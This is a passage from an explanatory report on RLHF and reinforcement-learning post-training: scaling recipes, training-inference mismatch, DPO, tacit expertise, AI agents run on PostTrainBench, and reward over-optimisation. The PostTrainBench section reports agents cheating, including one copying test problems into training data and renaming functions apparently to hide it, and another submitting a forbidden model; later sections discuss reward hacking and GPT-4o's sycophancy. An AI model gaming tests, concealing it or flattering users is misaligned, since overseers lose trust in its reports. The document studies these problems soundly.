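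The curve shows why small experiments can mislead. Suppose two recipes start at 0.20 and both have a B of 1.5. The first has a ceiling of 0.52 and gets halfway from its starting score to that ceiling in 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.61 and takes 2,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. The first recipe leads 0.36 to 0.31 after 1,000 GPU-hours but trails 0.52 to 0.59 after 16,000.

Khatri and colleagues found that small batches did better early on, but larger batches overtook them. Computing the last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the 0.02 margin of error they estimated from three identical runs. The choice of training loss also moved the ceiling, and two newer losses beat *DAPO*'s. Other choices, such as how to rescale advantages, mainly affected how quickly training approached its ceiling.

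The details also interact. When the researchers combined their best choices into one recipe, called ScaleRL, removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but the fix still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. Testing one choice at a time can therefore give the wrong idea of how much it helps in a finished system.

With a stable recipe, early results predicted later ones well. The researchers fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued training to 100,000. The results stayed close to the forecast. This makes reinforcement learning less risky, at least for teams that can afford the first half of the run.

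### When sampling and training software disagree

The precision fix worked because developers use one program to generate answers quickly and another to train the policy. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token. This is a new version of the dropout and temperature problem. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a small rounding difference can send a token through a different part of the network.

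*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares two training runs of a mixture-of-experts model that differed only in the software that generated the answers. With standard software, the reward on AIME problems reached 0.293 and then fell to 0.067. With software that exactly matched the training program, it reached 0.534 and was still improving.

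In a separate GRPO experiment, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 while the usual KL measurements stayed nearly flat, so a developer watching KL would have had no warning.

Mismatches between the sampling and training software on just a few tokens can make training fail. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports failures set off by a single token, to which the sampling software might give a probability above 40% and the training software only 1%. Elsewhere in the same answer, the two probabilities typically differed by about a tenth of a percentage point. The developers prevented these failures by filtering out the worst mismatches.

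Another remedy is to multiply each token's contribution by its training probability divided by its sampling probability. This is correct on average, but a few huge ratios can dominate an update. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, cap the ratio, with a tighter cap for tokens that the model is more confident about. When the model was very confident, however, the cap became tighter than the precision at which the software stored probabilities, so rounding errors triggered it. Limiting how tight the cap could get raised the average score on maths tests from 29.0 to 34.8.

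### Which lessons carry over to RLHF

The policy update works the same way wherever the reward comes from, so mismatched probabilities, poor clipping limits and misleading rewards for unfinished answers should also cause problems in RLHF. The reasoning experiments did not use reward models trained on human comparisons, so this is an inference, but a fairly safe one because the earlier reproductions found closely related faults.

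Advice about the KL penalty does not carry over as well. *DAPO* and ScaleRL both omit it, because a reasoning model may need to move far from its starting point and a program can still check its answers. A reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar text, and Zheng and colleagues needed the penalty to keep training stable. They also found supervised fine-tuning essential, whereas *DAPO* started from a base model.

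Replacing prompts that give no signal probably matters less in RLHF too, because a reward model rarely gives two different answers identical scores.

The ScaleRL curve needs the most care when applied to RLHF. With verifiable rewards, it predicts how many new problems the model will solve. A curve fitted to a reward model's scores would predict only those scores, which could keep rising while the answers got worse.

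### Whether DPO removed the need for this skill

DPO avoids much of this difficulty. It doesn't need PPO's extra components, and its basic form doesn't sample during training, so there is no mismatch between sampling and training software. A team that already has good comparisons can train with fairly ordinary code.

The team still has to choose β, find comparisons that suit its model, prepare the starting model and decide when to stop training. Finding workable data and settings had delayed open developers for months.

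Huang and colleagues trained DPO models and ordinary reward models on the same comparisons, in the same order and with the same learning rate. They then tested how accurately each model ranked pairs of summaries it had not seen, using the DPO models' probabilities to calculate their scores. The DPO models were less accurate than the reward models at all three model sizes, across four random seeds.

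The researchers suggest that DPO may be harder than training a reward model. A reward model can change a score a lot through its final layer, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens. DPO's implied scores for the summaries that raters preferred also generally fell during training, which means the policy became less likely to write them.

This test compared rankings and used a single value of β, so we cannot tell from it which method produces the better assistant. Rafailov and colleagues' results in DPO's favour do not settle the question either, because a PPO run can easily go wrong.

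DPO made preference training accessible to many more groups, but later practice suggests that it changed where skill is needed. Meta's repeated rounds of DPO for Llama 3 avoided PPO's difficulties but added decisions about what data to collect and when. Training reasoning models then brought back sampling and policy updates on a larger scale, so the older skills are still needed.

### What a checklist can fix

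Once someone has found a detail such as dropout or the padding token, others can add it to a checklist or build the fix into shared software. A team can check that every PPO ratio is 1 before the first update. It can also train briefly on one good and one bad answer and confirm that the good one becomes more likely, which would have caught OpenAI's flipped sign. Hugging Face closely matched OpenAI's curves, which is good evidence that people can pass on much of this knowledge through written details and working code.

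Reading training curves is harder to reduce to rules, because the same signal can mean different things. Longer answers were a warning in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, but the *DAPO* team often took them as a sign that the model was learning to reason at greater length. That team also tracked entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probabilities. A policy stops exploring when entropy is too low and may write gibberish when it is too high. The team got its best results when entropy rose slowly. It also found that the final training reward often had little relation to accuracy on new problems.

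Developers also have to decide which test results to trust. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that did well on OpenAI's benchmarks and in user trials. Expert testers thought it "felt off", but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the update turned out to flatter users excessively. Developers can now add such a test to their checklists, but catching the problem before the failure would have required someone to give the testers' vague unease more weight than the good results.

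Deciding when to stop training requires similar judgement. With verifiable rewards, developers can watch accuracy on held-out problems and estimate what more training would add. In RLHF, the reward may keep rising after the answers start to get worse. Developers can save copies of the policy during training and have people compare the copies' answers, but this costs money, and they have to decide how often to do it and how large a difference to act on. By the end of their study, Zheng and colleagues had not found a measurement that reliably predicted, during training, how good the assistant would be.

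## How scarce the expertise is

The claim that RLHF depends on know-how few people have combines four premises:

1. The quality of an assistant depends on the skill of the people who train it.
2. Nobody can learn all of that skill from publications.
3. Few people have it.
4. Nothing else can stand in for it.

The claim holds only if all four are true. If papers taught the skill, any good engineer could learn it, and if software could do the same job, it would hardly matter how few people had the skill.

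### Skill and results

Experiments on implementation details leave little doubt that skill affects results. One team raised its model's score on a maths contest from 30% to 50% by changing four details, while keeping the same base model and published method.

Managing a model's training also takes skill. Lambert's Interconnects article *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, which draws partly on private conversations with leaders of AI companies, uses Google and Meta as examples. Google went through reorganisations and muddled launches before it trained leading models consistently. Meta had talent and resources, but long gaps between releases. Neither company was short of money, so money alone doesn't produce a well-run team. Lambert's list of ways to fail includes forcing a colleague's work into the final model at the expense of its performance, and paying too much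 attention to a single test.

Lambert also reports that a team of more than 20 worked on training Tülu 3 from mid-July to late November 2024, with between 100 and 600 GPUs running at any time. They evaluated about 1,000 saved models, most of them from their own experiments. At a rental price of $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, the computing alone would cost between $0.7 million and $6.6 million. Lambert names computing power as the biggest bottleneck in such projects, followed by people willing to keep grinding through experiments with new data.

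### What publications leave out

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a similar problem among physicists. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, when no one else had got past about half an atmosphere. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at the laboratories trying to build their own. The laser was a good test of what papers can teach because it was cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and it either worked or it didn't. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

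Every successful builder had been in contact with someone who had a working laser. Written sources alone were not enough, and neither was advice from a go-between who had never built one. Collins explains one of the reasons in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The circuit diagram was correct but did not show the length of the wire between the capacitor and the top electrode. People working from the diagram naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long and its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) too high for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

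*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not put, or perhaps cannot put, into formulas, diagrams or instructions. Collins was writing about physics, but each of the five kinds he lists probably has a counterpart in RLHF.

| Kind of tacit knowledge | What happens | Likely counterpart in RLHF |
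|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Experts keep a trick secret, or a journal has no room for it | Details that seemed to be missing from DeepSeek's account of its maths training |
| Mismatched salience | Expert and learner pay attention to different things, so the learner doesn't know what to ask | A KL penalty that one team found critical and another found unimportant |
| Ostensive | Someone has to point to it or demonstrate it | Disputed summaries that OpenAI's researchers discussed with raters on video calls |
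| Unrecognised | Experts do something important without realising it | OpenAI's use of a software library with an unusual version of Adam |
| Uncognised | People can do something but cannot explain how | Testers' sense that a GPT-4o update "felt off" |

Collins's later study shows how little contact it can take to pass such knowledge on. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow had reported that a vibrating sapphire crystal lost its energy very slowly. Western laboratories never got above about an eighth of the Russian figure. In 1998, a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow and a Russian physicist spent a week in Glasgow, without success. He returned for another week in 1999, and together they reached at least twice the old Western record. One of the Glasgow physicists then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

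Tacit knowledge also becomes routine when people notice what they have been doing and write it down, or when somebody packages the procedure so that users no longer need to understand it. Collins calls the packaged version a "turnkey" method. RLHF is much easier to package than laser building was, because working code has to specify every setting, including the ones its programmers never thought about. But the code doesn't record why they chose a setting, what they tried first, or how they would change it for another model.

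### A good team with a complete recipe

Good machine-learning engineers who have never done RLHF probably need little more than a complete recipe (the paper, code, data and settings), the same base model and enough GPUs to repeat published RLHF work. Lambert thinks that two to four focused engineers could apply an approach like Tülu 3's, but that advancing the state of the art takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Ai2 released Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 in the same month, November 2024. When Timbers asked how the team got from the first to the second, Lambert replied, "We just applied the recipe." This was an easy case, though, because the team had developed the recipe itself.

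The difficulty starts when engineers change something. Lambert found it harder to move a recipe to a different base model than to a larger model of the same family. Published advice sometimes conflicts, so it may not help. Timbers points out in Interconnects that the developers of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, two Chinese models from early 2026, both changed the sampling temperature during training. One team recommends lowering it and the other recommends raising it, so an engineer who had read both papers would still have to run the experiment.

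The engineers would also lack most of the history of failed experiments. A recipe mainly records the choices that were kept, and Ai2 tested hundreds of models to arrive at the recipe for Tülu 3. Lambert says organisations often ask him for advice on post-training, but that he could not give any without spending 20 hours a week on the details of their recipe. He says even a fully documented recipe is "definitely still hard to modify and study".

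The recipe might not include the human comparisons either, because standard contracts often forbid buyers from releasing them. Although this is a shortage of data, buying replacement comparisons takes skill.

Finally, a recipe may need a larger or better-coordinated organisation than the team has. Lambert says that developing Olmo 3, Ai2's reasoning model of November 2025, took Ai2 close to the limit of what it could organise. Its developers therefore added reasoning to the three-stage Tülu 3 recipe instead of rebuilding DeepSeek's. Lambert thinks the newer recipes can ultimately produce better models, and one of their attractions is that a big company can assign each specialist model to a different group. However, Nvidia found that specialist models trained in very different ways did not merge well, which it attributed to developing them in parallel.

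So a competent team can copy a result from a good recipe, and tacit knowledge matters mainly when the team wants to adapt or improve the recipe. Even then, the team may not need an expert's help. The team that went from 30% to 50% worked out what was missing by experiment. It knew what score to aim for and could check automatically whether each change had helped. A team doing RLHF with human judgements has neither advantage, so it probably depends more on experience.

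### How many people have it

In May 2025, eight sources gave Reuters estimates of the number of elite AI researchers, which ranged from a few dozen to about a thousand (*OpenAI, Google, xAI vie for superstar AI talent*, Gulf Times). The wide range suggests that the sources were not all counting the same thing. The estimates also covered everyone who had made an outsized contribution to language models in general, including their design and pretraining.

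Estimates from China have the same limitation. A 2026 华尔街见闻 article on the fight for AI staff, *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, cites a headhunter who told the news site 36Kr that about 200 people in the country could lead a large pretraining project. When ByteDance began systematically recruiting core researchers in 2024, its list had a few hundred names.

Pretraining expertise is probably rarer than post-training expertise. A company does only a few big pretraining runs a year, so few people get to lead one. Post-training experiments are smaller and run more or less continuously. About 80% of the Tülu 3 post-training experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and finished in less than a day, so a newcomer could make a mistake and try again the next day. Lambert considers post-training far more approachable than pretraining for organisations outside the frontier, "though still extremely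 hard". None of these counts measures how many people can do RLHF well, but the number is probably larger than the pretraining figures suggest.

Companies pay heavily to get these people. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that core specialists at ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, routinely earn 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) or more a year after three to five years' experience. That figure covers specialists in pretraining and infrastructure as well as post-training. In the United States, Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who had overseen AI models at Apple, for hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

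High pay is weak evidence of a large gap in skill, however. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) explains why, using the economist Sherwin Rosen's idea that a small difference in ability can lead to a huge difference in pay if one person's work reaches a very large market and hiring more people can't make up for lower quality. Suppose a company has enough computing power for ten large experiments at a time. A superstar learns something useful from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring several very good researchers may not help, because they may all learn from the same two. The third insight could improve a product with around a billion users, so the company will pay a great deal for someone who is only a little better.

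Employers are also partly paying for information. Chinese researchers use the word "recipe" for everything a team has learned about data mixtures, model size, training methods and tricks. A full experiment with a very large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, so it may be cheaper to hire someone who already knows the result. One contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 moved to Moonshot in 2026 and worked mainly on post-training for programming agents, one of Zhipu's strengths. Some candidates reveal their team's methods in job interviews.

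The high pay is good evidence that the papers leave out valuable knowledge, since companies would not pay so much for something they could read. But the knowledge becomes less scarce each time a specialist changes employers. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI research unit in about a year, and roughly 30 of them went to Tencent. An employee told 36Kr that the unit keeps two teams of similar ability in some core areas, so that one can take over if a competitor hires the other. Few developers could afford to do this, but none could if the skill were as rare as the highest salaries suggest.

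### Scarce people and scarce computing power

A small laboratory that cannot keep up with OpenAI may lack skilled people, or it may have them but lack enough computers. More training courses would help only in the first case.

Lambert now puts more weight on resources. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, he argued that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of its cost, as pretraining was at the start of 2023. He thinks a lot of funding and commitment can solve this. He showed a SemiAnalysis estimate that, between early 2024 and late 2026, the share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing power used for pretraining fell from 67% to 7%, while the share used for post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%.

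Part of the growth comes from the tasks themselves. In one day of a Microsoft training run, the median attempt at a software engineering problem took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with two minutes and one turn for a question about following instructions. Many tasks also need another language model to grade the result. An expert can reduce this work but not eliminate it.

The shortage of experts is partly an effect of the shortage of computing power, because people learn to manage large training runs by working on them. 36Kr reports that only a few big companies and top laboratories in China can offer experience of training on 10,000 GPUs. Lambert sees something similar in research, where people with access to computing power are much more likely to succeed.

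### Recipes, libraries and rented training

Teams that can't hire experts can reuse much of their work. Free software such as Hugging Face's TRL and LlamaFactory includes training methods with many known fixes built in. Published methods also spread quickly. DeepSeek and Nvidia both adopted Xiaomi's multi-teacher on-policy distillation within about five months, and Lambert says the latest GPT models use it too.

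Developers can also borrow expertise by imitating a model that was trained with it. Most of the example answers for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning came from Qwen and DeepSeek models. For DPO, its developer, Ai2, made comparisons without human raters by pairing answers from larger and smaller models in the same family, assuming the larger model's answer was better. This let Ai2 build a strong reasoning model without repeating everything Qwen's and DeepSeek's developers had done, but it relied on those developers continuing to release good models.

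Developers can rent the training system as well. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, lets customers train a model without managing their own GPUs, and the programming company Cursor used a service from Fireworks for its training run. Such a service can also fix mismatches between sampling and training software, since the same provider runs both. Timbers recommends that academics and new post-training companies start this way. But he adds that several firms have offered reinforcement learning or fine-tuning as a service and none has become a big success. Lambert thinks Tinker has done better than most people expected.

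These services handle the machines and software, but the customer still has to choose the data, define the reward and decide whether the new model is better. A new team can limit the number of difficult choices by using a conservative recipe, as Microsoft's did with MAI-Thinking-1. Timbers praises the team for choosing that recipe and executing it well, because he has often seen teams change too many things at once and fail.

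### Whether AI agents can do the work

The most direct way to test whether AI agents can replace experts is to have them do the post-training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one GPU. The agents had to find or write their own data and code. The benchmark paired each of four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with each of seven tests, for 28 combinations. Agents were not allowed to train on the test questions, alter the marking or submit a different model. Another AI model checked for cheating, and any run that broke the rules got the original base model's score.

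The overall result is a weighted average. The weight of each test is proportional to

1 / (score of the makers' own assistants − score of the base models).

A test therefore counts for more if ordinary post-training raises scores on it only a little. Contest maths has about 23% of the total weight, and function calling, in which a model must write a correct command for another program, has about 7%.

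The best agent in the March 2026 results was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code. Without training, the base models averaged 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | Base models with examples | Trained by the best agent | Makers' own assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |
| Function calling | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
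| School maths | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Programming | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Contest maths | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Creative writing | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |

The agent's entire lead over base models that were given examples comes from function calling. On the other six tests combined, it did slightly worse. Rank and colleagues explain that base models often know the answer but give it in the wrong format. They expect an agent to reach about 30% just by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers.

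On narrow tasks, AI agents sometimes train models better than professionals do. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own assistant version of the model. However, the agent was training for only that test, while Google was training a general assistant.

PostTrainBench provides little evidence about RLHF itself, because every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, always with rewards from automatic checks, and Opus 4.6 did so in just 3% of its tasks. Across all the runs, one agent tried DPO once, and none used PPO or trained a reward model. The test closest to RLHF is creative writing, in which a judge compares two pieces of writing. The best agent fell furthest behind the makers' assistants on that test.

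Some agents also cheated. In the later, larger round of testing, the judge flagged 23 runs by five agents for using test material or a forbidden model. Opus 4.6 had the best overall score but was flagged most often, in 12 of its 84 runs. In one case, it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, apparently to hide the copying. Kimi K2.5 submitted the makers' own assistant after several failed attempts at training. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it must not use OpenAI's service to write training data, then did so hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its working memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro never cheated and still came second overall, with 21.6%. Someone with enough expertise to spot a contaminated dataset still had to design the checks on the agents' work.

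*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents get better at this when given human know-how as written procedures and tools. Agents had to do a small trial before any full run, read 15 random answers after each evaluation, and decide whether each kind of failure came from the data, the training or the prompt format. GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2% to 26.9%. The weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved more, from 12.1% to 19.6%.

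So some of the know-how can be written down, and it helps an inexperienced trainer most. But it closed only about 13% of the gap between GPT-5.4's results and those of the makers' assistants. Missing expertise may not explain the rest, because the makers also used thousands of GPU-hours and the agent had ten.

Agents have improved quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, while the makers' assistants still score 51.1%. By November 2026, the best agent had reached 43.8% on a revised version of the test.

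That last figure does not mean that agents have closed most of the gap. Rank and colleagues had planned to replace tests that became too easy and add newer base models. Either change alters the average and its weights, which depend on how the base models and the makers' assistants score. To measure progress, someone would have to run the same agent on both versions. Even on one version, small differences mean little. GPT-5.4 scored 20.2% in Rank and colleagues' tests but 23.2% in Yu and colleagues' baseline, which used a different type of GPU.

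John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, thinks judgement is still a bottleneck. In a September interview, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that a model may write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times more productive, because research is held up wherever the model's judgement is weaker or it can't check its own work well enough. Much of the work in RLHF requires such judgement or is hard for a model to check. But agents are improving so fast that the lack of a substitute for human experts looks like the least durable of the four premises.

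### Consequences for safety

If expertise is scarce, less skilled developers may train less safe assistants. A newcomer can copy a method for improving programming and see the score go up, but may have no test for whether the model flatters users or helps with dangerous requests. For example, the agent that beat Google at function calling had one score to improve, and none of the seven tests measured whether the new model would refuse to do harm. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show how much less safe such models are.

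But newcomers can build on an assistant that a more experienced team has trained for safety, or use a reward model that somebody else has released. They would still need to check that the safe behaviour survived their own training.

Scarcity may also concentrate influence in a few companies. Around a billion people use ChatGPT, which runs on a handful of models, so a poor decision by a small group of trainers can affect all those users. This concentration weakens when staff change companies and methods are published, but competitors that share staff and methods may also end up with assistants that have the same faults. A regulator may also find it easier to watch a few companies than hundreds. Teaching more people to do RLHF would not reduce the concentration if they lacked the computing power to apply their training.

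There may also be too few outsiders who can check a company's work. Collins points out that tacit knowledge makes it hard to tell how much effort repeating someone else's result should take. If an outside group fails to reproduce a company's safety training, the method may not work, or the group may have missed an unstated detail like the capacitor wire.

Many checks don't require this expertise. Someone who has never trained a model can ask a finished assistant for dangerous advice and record its response. It takes more knowledge to work out why the assistant failed, or whether the company's fix is likely to last.

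Access to the people doing the work can help with that. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian measurements were right, although they had not yet seen a high one, because the Russians worked carefully and seemed trustworthy. The physicists turned out to be correct, but a safety inspector should want stronger evidence than a good impression. Lambert suggests that Nvidia release some of its specialist models and the general model from before the merger, so that other researchers could study that stage of training without paying for the earlier stages.

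## What happens when the score is pushed too far

Over-optimisation means training a model so far that its reward model score keeps rising while its answers get worse. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Over-optimisation is harder to catch than ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, so developers test it on examples they held back. An over-optimised policy can pass that test because the reward model also gives it high scores on new prompts. The fault is in the scoring, so developers can detect it only with some other measure of quality.

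Over-optimisation can happen without deliberate cheating, because training makes any high-scoring answer more likely, whether or not the policy can identify why it scored well. A capable policy might also work out how its reward model scores answers and manipulate it on purpose. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) thought their models were too weak for deliberate manipulation and warned that their results might not hold for models capable of it.

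### Why a search for high scores finds errors

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and vary equally, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the policy writes 16 answers and the reward model picks the best, the winner's score will be about 2.5 above average. Its quality will be only about 1.25 above average, because the reward model has picked an answer that is partly good and partly lucky. For bell-shaped variation, the share of the gain that is real is

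variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

This kind of error is fairly harmless. It removes half of each gain, but quality still rises with the score, so more selection never makes the answers worse.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy changes. Suppose the longer answers in the comparisons were usually better because they contained more information. The reward model could learn that longer is better, which was true of the lengths it saw. Training then pushes the policy towards much longer answers, where extra words add nothing but still raise the score. Gao and colleagues think most of the fall in quality comes from failures like this, outside the range of the training data.

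### The 2022 experiment

Measuring the fall in true quality with human raters would have taken a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with its scores, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the smaller models. They could check that quality, as the gold model defined it, at any point.

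True quality rose and then fell. The researchers described the curves using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: quality = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (a − b × ln d).

Here a describes the early gains, b describes how quickly they fade, and each method has its own values of a and b. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, this means a − 2bd = 0, so d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, it means a − b ln d − b = 0, so d = exp(a/b − 1).

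In an example with made-up values, a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| Distance d | KL | Quality with best-of-n | Quality with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 12 | 144 | – | 1.24 |
| 20.1 | 403 | – | 0 |

Best-of-n reaches its peak with about 147 answers per prompt. It would need about 24 million to reach a KL of 16, so the later rows are not achievable in practice. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL for the same improvement in the real experiment, so a KL of 10 is not equivalent for the two methods.

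The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models moved the peak further out. In reinforcement learning, b fell steadily with reward model size while a stayed about the same. If a larger reward model cut b from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example, the peak would move from 7.4 to 20.1 and its height would double to 3.0. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

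More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and K).

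Comparisons give information only about the answers they include and similar ones, so finding a good answer is like picking the best of a limited random sample. The best of a sample improves very slowly as the sample grows. Under the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%. The formula also implies that developers should let the policy move further only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

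Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule fitted well, even when random noise flipped a third of the labels, but a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in several tests. Neither experiment used human judgements for training, so both leave out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

### Longer answers and bold type

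Answer length is the best-documented real case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter assistants on three sets of comparisons. They then grouped the answers by length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. If training had mainly improved the content, the reward should have risen within these groups.

On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of answers to general questions, only 2% of the gain in score came from improvements among answers of similar length. Nearly all the rest came from longer answers, as the average grew from 100 tokens to 230. Improvements at similar length made up 27% of the gain for dialogue and 53% for technical questions, where the answers were already close to the length limit.

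The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting assistant beat the fine-tuned model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the assistant trained with the real reward model. On dialogue, the length formula did slightly better than the real reward model, 64% to 63%.

The judges were language models, which may be biased toward long answers, but that bias doesn't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model won only 48% of the time, although those answers were longer than the ones from length training. The length formula also did worse without a KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive text to reach the target length. Some of the extra length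 was probably useful, but the reward model contributed little beyond what a word count could.

One attempt to stop the reward model from favoring longer answers was to balance the comparisons, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this removed the link between length and score, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Another change to the model's training halved the correlation between length and score without reducing accuracy.

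Formatting causes similar trouble. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested pairs of answers that differed in only one feature, such as bold text. An unbiased judge would choose each version equally often. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75%. In the human comparisons the paper examined, people also tended to choose answers with bold text and lists, but not those with emojis or links.

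Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues started with comparisons that contained no lists, then added some in which the answer with a list always won. These additions made up 0.7% of the data and raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Training the assistant with DPO on answers ranked by these reward models then made it use more bold text and lists. This happened even with the reward model trained without biased examples, because deleting every example with bold text had not quite removed the preference for it.

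A policy can add bullet points much more easily than it can improve an argument, so it learns to add them first. Words and bullet points are easy to count, and Lambert considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy.

### Loss of variety

Training can also make an assistant's answers too alike, even if the reward model ranks them correctly. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured this by sampling 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They counted distinct sequences of words, compared the answers' meanings, and checked how often sentences contradicted or implied each other. RLHF produced substantially less varied answers to the same prompt than supervised fine-tuning did. Answers to different prompts also became more alike on some measures, but by a smaller amount. However, the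 RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

The training goal is part of the cause. With a small β, a slightly higher score can give one answer nearly all the probability. But the goal's exact solution doesn't change the relative probabilities of answers with the same score, so a hundred jokes with equal scores should keep their original proportions after training.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they don't survive because raters prefer familiar text. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to read. Suppose the score is true quality plus α times the logarithm of the answer's starting probability. Substituting this into the exact solution gives

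new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

Suppose the starting model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the more familiar joke's share rises to 92%.

To measure α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and tested whether the more typical answer got a higher helpfulness rating. It did, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure typicality. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but weaker evidence of a bias, because typical text may also be clearer, and clarity is a fair reason to rate an answer as more helpful. The estimates also use the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so we cannot insert them directly into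 the formula to predict how much variety a model will lose.

RLHF isn't the only cause of reduced variety. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised fine-tuning also affects variety, but in a different way. The problem has persisted in more recent work. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested models on prompts that called for an even spread of choices, and more than 94% of calls returned the same option. *PRISM* (2026) points out that a lack of variety also hampers later reinforcement learning, since a policy that keeps trying versions of one solution has little new to learn from.

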